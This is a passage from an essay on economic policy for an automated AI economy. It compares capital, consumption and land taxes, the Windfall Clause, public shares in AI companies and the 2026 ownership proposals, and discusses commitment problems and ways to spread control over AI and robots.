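Even in Qatar, the benefits have not been secure for everyone. In the mid-2000s the government stripped thousands of members of the Ghufran clan of their citizenship, after accusing some of them of supporting a failed coup in 1996. They also lost state jobs, housing and free health care. The government later restored citizenship to most of them, but some families were still stateless more than a decade later, and they could not vote out the people responsible.

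## Taxes, public ownership and agreements made in advance

Voters who still choose their government can try to secure a share of automated industry before anyone can refuse them. They can tax its owners, make the public one of the owners, or persuade companies to agree now to give up part of their future profits. The table compares the main options by how much they could raise, who would pay, whether they would still work if factories moved abroad, and how the people who control the industry could cancel them.

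| Measure | What it could raise | Who pays | If factories move abroad | How controllers could cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive capital tax | A large share of output | Owners, and workers while wages still matter | Revenue falls, perhaps very fast | Repeal |
| Consumption tax | Little, if owners reinvest nearly everything | Everyone who spends | Revenue holds up unless the owners move too | Repeal |
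| Land and resource tax | At most about 5% of income today | Owners of land and minerals | The land stays, but its rent may fall | Repeal |
| Windfall Clause | Up to half of the very largest profits | Shareholders of firms that signed | The promise still applies | Breaking the contract, or reporting no profit |
| Public shareholding | The same fraction of profits as of shares | Existing shareholders, or taxpayers if the state buys the shares | The shares still count | Withholding dividends, issuing new shares or seizing the fund |

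Governments will need some of these measures if wages shrink. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, a chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − *α*) ÷ [1 + *ε* × (1 − *α*)]

*α* is capital's share of income, and *ε* measures how strongly people cut their hours when taxes reduce their pay. If *ε* is 0.5, the most a tax on wages can raise is 50% of output when capital receives a third of income, 18% when it receives 80%, and 5% when it receives 95%. American governments now collect about 25% of GDP in taxes of all kinds. Even raising 18% would require a tax rate of 91% on wages.

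### A progressive tax on capital

A progressive capital tax takes a larger percentage from people who own more. Trammell and Patel call a worldwide tax of this kind "essentially the only way" to stop inequality from becoming extreme after full automation. They want governments to redistribute capital as well as cash, because people who live on payments depend on whoever pays them, and owning machines would give them some power of their own.

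They would tax large inheritances most heavily. About half of what people leave to their heirs is money they saved for old age and did not live to spend, so taxing inheritances deters saving less than taxing the living does. The revenue could top up small inheritances, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn.

Any tax on capital would slow an industry that grows by reinvesting. Suppose a network of factories produces half its own value each year and its owners reinvest 90% of what they keep. Without a tax, it grows by 45% a year and is 41 times its original size after ten years. If the government takes 20% of the output and spends it on the population, the network grows by 36% a year and is 22 times its original size after ten years. That is about half as large as it would have been without the tax, but the population receives a fifth of the output instead of none.

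Albrecht objects that capital taxes would hurt workers for as long as labour still matters. If savers want to earn 4% after tax and the government takes a fifth of their return, machines have to earn 5% before tax. Owners therefore stop building until machines are scarce enough to earn that much. Each worker then has fewer machines to work with, so wages fall. A worldwide tax would not prevent this, because owners who have nowhere else to invest can still spend their money instead of saving it.

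A tax on capital income can cost workers more in lost wages than it raises in revenue. In an economy with no depreciation, where capital receives a third of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1, a 20% tax on capital income eventually lowers output and wages by about 11%. For every $100 the economy used to produce, workers lose $7 in wages and the tax raises $6, so they end up worse off even if the government gives them all the revenue.

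Trammell and Patel recommend the tax for an economy where wages make up almost none of total income. If machines return 40% a year and savers require only 4%, an owner who pays half of the return in tax still earns 20% and keeps building, though more slowly. Even if this lowers wages, people who earn almost nothing from work would lose little, and they could gain much from the tax revenue.

Both arguments can be right at different times. Albrecht's argument applies to the transition, which could last decades, and assumes that savers have had time to adjust fully. In the first years of a tax, factory owners bear most of it because the factories already exist. A tax that fell only on rent would not discourage building at all, because owners would have built for a smaller return.

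Albrecht's argument is a reason to delay the tax until wages matter less, but by then the owners may be able to stop it. A government could avoid this problem by passing the law early and having the tax start automatically when labour's share of income falls below a set level.

### How high returns speed capital flight

Owners can move capital abroad without moving any machines, by making their new investments there. Suppose a company has equal capital in two countries that both tax its profits at 10%. One country then raises its rate to 30%, and the company puts all its new investment into the other. The example, which extends one of Trammell and Patel's, assumes that the company reinvests its whole return and that old machines last.

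| Yearly return | Share of capital left in the higher-tax country after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 48% | 39% | 31% |
| 20% | 42% | 20% | 8% |
| 100% | 25% | 1.6% | 0.05% |

At a 5% return, the 30% rate brings in more money for the first 22 years than the old rate would have. At a 100% return, that lasts only 19 months, so a government with an election every four years would see both the gain and the loss within one term.

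Wear and tear speeds up the process, because owners can replace worn-out machines abroad. If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, the 31% in the first row would fall to 11%. Trammell and Patel add that owners could also build on the open ocean or in space, where it may be unclear who can tax them.

Large countries can now pressure tax havens. A 2010 American law imposed a 30% tax on payments from the United States to foreign banks that did not report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up much of its banking secrecy. Such pressure works because havens are small and need access to bigger economies. After full automation, a country that attracted most of the world's new factories could outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

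A government could instead charge companies according to what they sell in the country, so that moving a factory abroad would not reduce the bill. Growiec and colleagues describe one such proposal, in which a firm's contribution to a public fund depends on its domestic sales. But the charge would raise money only if the company wanted to sell there, and a company whose controllers used it mostly to build rockets and more factories might not.

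Governments could also charge for the machines before anyone builds them. In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, they cap the total number of robots and AI chips, auction permits to make them, and pay the revenue out as the citizens' dividend. Growiec and colleagues judge that owners would find this kind of charge harder to evade than a tax on existing machines, because inspectors could watch the zones where companies were allowed to build. It would work only if every important country joined the agreement.

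### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on a consumption tax, such as a sales tax or value-added tax. Such a tax does not discourage saving if the rate stays constant. Suppose it doubles all prices. Someone with $100 can buy $50 worth of goods now, or invest the money, double it and buy $100 worth later. Waiting doubles what they can buy, just as it would without the tax. An income tax of 50% would take half the investment return, so they would gain less by waiting.

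A consumption tax also reaches old fortunes, because owners pay it when they spend them. Raising all present American tax revenue this way would require a rate of about 37.5%. Owners could not avoid the tax by moving their factories abroad, unless they moved too. Poor households spend a larger share of their income than rich ones, so the tax would need to come with an equal payment to everyone.

A consumption tax may raise little, because consumption may become a tiny part of the economy. If only 5% of output went to consumption and the rest to factories, rockets and weapons, a 37.5% tax would raise about 1.4% of output. A rate of 900%, which would take $9 of every $10 that people spent, would raise 4.5%. The tax could make living standards more equal but would barely slow the controllers' expansion. Trammell and Patel add that owners may wait to spend until a government cuts the rate, and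 that capital would keep concentrating in the meantime.

For an economy like this, Korinek and Lockwood switch to taxing capital directly. Their model has an AI system that owns all the machines and does not consume anything the government can tax. They suggest that it also fits a few human owners who are too rich to care about consuming more. The government then has to decide how much to take each year and how much to leave growing. In the simplest case

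best tax rate = 1 − *β*

where *β* is the value people place on consumption next year compared with the same consumption now. If *β* is 0.96, the rate is 4%. The tax applies to the machines as well as their new output, so it takes more than it seems to. If $100 of machines becomes $120 in a year after the owner's own spending, the tax takes $4.80, or 24% of the $20 gain.

When people care more about a steady standard of living, the same growth gives a rate of about 11%, which takes nearly $13 of the $20. People who expect to be far richer later have good reason to take more now. But the model has no rival countries, and its owner can't move abroad or refuse to pay, so it gives a target for a government that can enforce its taxes.

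### Taxing land and natural resources

Economists have recommended taxing land since the nineteenth century because owners cannot move it abroad or make less of it in response. The landowner pays the tax, which gives nobody a reason to produce less. Korinek and Lockwood extend the idea to radio frequencies, satellite orbits and rare mineral deposits.

The resources being taxed earn at most about 5% of world income, so even a 100% tax would raise only about $625 per person a year today. Trammell and Patel conclude that this is too little to limit inequality. The same share could still be enough to live on well if output grew. After ten doublings, 5% of output would be $640,000 per person a year.

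Valuing land separately from what stands on it is difficult, but orbits and frequencies are simpler, because governments already decide who may use them. Since 2000, American law has barred the FCC from auctioning the frequencies used for international satellite services. Congress could lift that ban before companies fill the best orbits. After that, any charge would look like confiscation, and the companies would fight it.

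### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous relative to world output. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

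A company with profits of 5% of world output, or $5.5 trillion at present, would owe about $890 billion a year. That is 16% of its profits and about $110 for each person on Earth. Anthropic's share price implies a steady profit of $150 billion, just above the first threshold, so the company would owe about $400 million. Signing therefore costs a company very little unless it becomes far more profitable than any company in history.

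The clause would have the same loophole as a tax on profits if companies could deduct the full cost of new factories. The contract would have to count reinvested earnings, and someone outside the company would have to check them.

A company can later drop such a promise, as OpenAI did. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the caps going to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it removed the caps in a restructuring that gave the non-profit about 26% of the shares. Those shares may be worth more than the old claim if OpenAI has ordinary success, but the non-profit lost its right to everything above the caps, which would have been worth most if profits became extreme. The attorneys general of two states reviewed the change and allowed it.

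### The ownership proposals of 2026

Several politicians and companies have proposed giving the public shares in AI companies. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published a paper recommending a public wealth fund, which would hold shares for the public and pay out or spend the returns. According to The Decoder, the paper also recommends higher taxes on top earners' capital gains and warns that the gains from AI could concentrate in firms like OpenAI, but does not specify how to pay for the fund. The paper also proposes faster safety-net programmes and quicker construction of the power grid, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page introducing the paper, calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June the company had received more than 400 responses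 and was choosing researchers to fund.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a later, more specific plan for OpenAI to donate between 1 and 5% of its shares to start such a fund, without taxpayers' money. The plan followed more than a year of talks with White House officials. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5% as well. In July the idea was still under discussion.

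In early June, President Trump told reporters on Air Force One that there were ways to give Americans pieces of the AI companies and that he might discuss a partnership with their leaders as soon as the following week, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *ترمب يلمح لإنشاء صندوق سيادي للاستثمار بشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Later that month he was still exploring government stakes, according to Hale's *'It would make 'em rich'* (2026). His remarks do not commit him to a percentage, a method or a date.

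Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further, with a bill that would put 50% of leading AI companies' shares in public hands. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, it will lapse and he would have to introduce it again. A July 2026 poll found 69% support for public ownership, which suggests that the idea appeals to people beyond the left. But answers about an unfamiliar policy can change a great deal when the question mentions its costs or its sponsor, so the poll is weak evidence of how a long campaign would end.

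Dario Amodei has emphasized taxes more. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he supports progressive taxation, either of everyone or of AI companies in particular. He tells billionaires that they will get a badly designed tax if they do not support a well-designed one. In 2025 he had suggested a levy of perhaps 3% on AI companies' revenue. Based on Anthropic's latest quarterly figures, that levy would raise about $2 billion a year from Anthropic, or $6 per American. Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on AI services to matter less over time, as software's share of income shrinks.

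South Korea's version, a citizen dividend, is also only an idea so far. It shows that a country without a leading AI company might still have gains from AI to share, since South Korean firms make much of the memory that AI chips need.

### What a public stake would be worth

At Anthropic's value of $1.5 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $75 billion, or about $220 per American, and a 50% stake would be worth about $2,200 per American. If the company earned $150 billion a year and paid it all out as dividends, each American would receive $22 a year from the 5% stake or $220 from the 50% stake, which is too little to replace anyone's wages.

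The stake would matter much more in the scenario. If AI companies' profits came to a tenth of world output after ten doublings, 5% of those profits would be about $1.5 million a year for each American. The same money would give everyone on Earth about $64,000 a year, but none of the American proposals described above would share it that widely.

Korinek and Lockwood compare shares held by a public fund to insurance, because the shares pay little if AI disappoints and most when revenue from wage taxes is collapsing. The fund also keeps its claim on profits when a company builds its factories abroad. But shares do not guarantee an income. A company that reinvests all its profits pays no dividends, and if a company doubles its number of shares without giving the fund any, a 5% stake becomes 2.5%. The fund would therefore need a right to new shares and perhaps a minimum dividend.

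Governments could also give the shares to individuals, which economists call universal basic capital. Growiec and colleagues favour this because the payments grow with the capital stock, whereas owners could lobby to make a cash benefit grow more slowly. They argue that people should not be able to sell the shares, since ownership would otherwise become concentrated again. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in 1992, and many people sold theirs cheaply to get through very high inflation. A small group later controlled much of the country's industry.

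Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the companies want to give the government shares to insure themselves against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits. A government that owned 5% of OpenAI would lose money whenever it restricted the company or let it fail. The shares could still be worth accepting, but legislators should not treat them as a substitute for a tax or a safety law.

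David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, warns that state ownership would combine state and corporate power. This objection is serious, because the joint council in the opening scenario combines them in the same way. In 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel. It agreed to stay off the board and, with some exceptions, to vote as the board recommended. These terms limit officials' power over Intel, but they also give the public almost no say in how the company is run.

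Private ownership does not keep economic and political power apart either, since a private company can still capture a state. Officials would have less power to misuse if an independent fund held small stakes in many companies, as Norway's does, than if the president could vote a half share in each leading AI company.

### The commitment problem

A commitment problem arises when someone would gain by making a promise now and by breaking it later. The rich have this problem in Acemoglu and Robinson's account of democracy, and an AI company that promised to share a future fortune would have it too. People who foresee this have little reason to give up anything for the promise.

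A surprise tax on existing capital is efficient in theory, because nobody can avoid it by building less. But a government that imposes one will struggle to convince investors that it won't impose another, and they may build less or leave. Korinek and Lockwood therefore set this tax aside as impractical.

Agreements should be easier to reach before anyone knows who will lead. Suppose five companies have equal chances of winning a $10 trillion yearly profit, and the losers will get nothing. Before the race, a promise to give the public 20% costs each company an expected $400 billion a year. Once the winner is known, the same promise costs it $2 trillion a year and the others nothing, so only the winner has to be persuaded, and it has the most power to refuse. The companies could also insure one another by agreeing to split the profit equally, since most people would prefer a certain $2 trillion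 to a 20% chance of $10 trillion.

This advantage is already shrinking. A company that thinks it has a 60% chance of winning expects to pay three times as much as one with a 20% chance, and the leaders of AI companies tend to be confident about their chances. The United States expects to stay ahead, so it has less reason to sign an international agreement than it would if the race were even.

Signing an agreement early makes a promise easier to get but does nothing to enforce it. Handing over shares now is safer than promising a payment later, because to back out, a company would have to take away something people already owned. Legal protection can also be partial. In Alaska, the constitution protects the state's oil fund but not the dividend paid from it. A 1976 amendment put part of the state's oil revenue into a permanent fund, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend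 from the fund's earnings. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut.

Alaskans could at least vote the governor out, and he did not win another term. If a ruler's robots ignored the courts, a court order or a share certificate would not protect anyone, so agreements about income depend on agreements about who controls the machines.

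### Spreading control

Trammell and Patel argue that if income were all that mattered, the state could own all the capital and divide the proceeds equally. Their main reason for keeping private ownership after full automation is to spread power.

Public ownership of shares spreads power only if the shares carry enough votes. Suppose a company's founders own 10% of its shares, with 20 votes each, and all other shares have one vote. The founders would have 69% of the votes. A public fund with 5% of the shares would have under 2%, and even a fund with 50% would have only 17%. A law that gave the public half of the shares without changing the voting rules could therefore make people richer but leave the founders in control.

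A golden share lets its holder veto certain company decisions. The American government received one in 2025 when a Japanese company bought U.S. Steel. Its terms give the veto to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and afterwards to two government departments. A similar veto over an AI company would add to the president's power. A veto that required a vote of the legislature would spread control more widely, and could cover a few major decisions, such as selling robots to the police or giving one person command of the robots.

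Giving several parties access to the most capable AI would also help. Legislators who had to rely on the president's AI for advice could not easily tell whether a proposal was a trap. Courts, opposition parties and independent auditors would need systems of similar quality, supplied under contracts that neither the president nor any single company could cancel. But wider access also gives more people the means to misuse AI, so the most dangerous abilities might have to be limited to fewer, closely supervised users.

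Legislative oversight works best when officials need permission to continue. The American constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time, so a single vote cannot let a president keep an army indefinitely. Congress could apply the same idea to robots by making their authorisation expire unless both houses renewed it. The robots would have to be designed to stop working when it expired, and outside experts would have to check that they did. Two years might be too long if the number of robots doubled every few months.

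International agreements could stop countries from competing to offer the lowest taxes or the weakest controls. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies, which shows that coordination on capital taxes is possible. But President Trump rejected the agreement in January 2025, and a year later the United States, home to many of the most profitable companies, was strong enough to get the participating countries to exempt American multinationals from its main rules.

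A treaty on AI would need stronger penalties, because its leading member could gain far more by leaving. Countries that supply chips, machine tools or minerals could agree to stop sales to any member that broke the limits, and inspectors could count factories while there were still few of them. Both measures would weaken once one country could make everything it needed.
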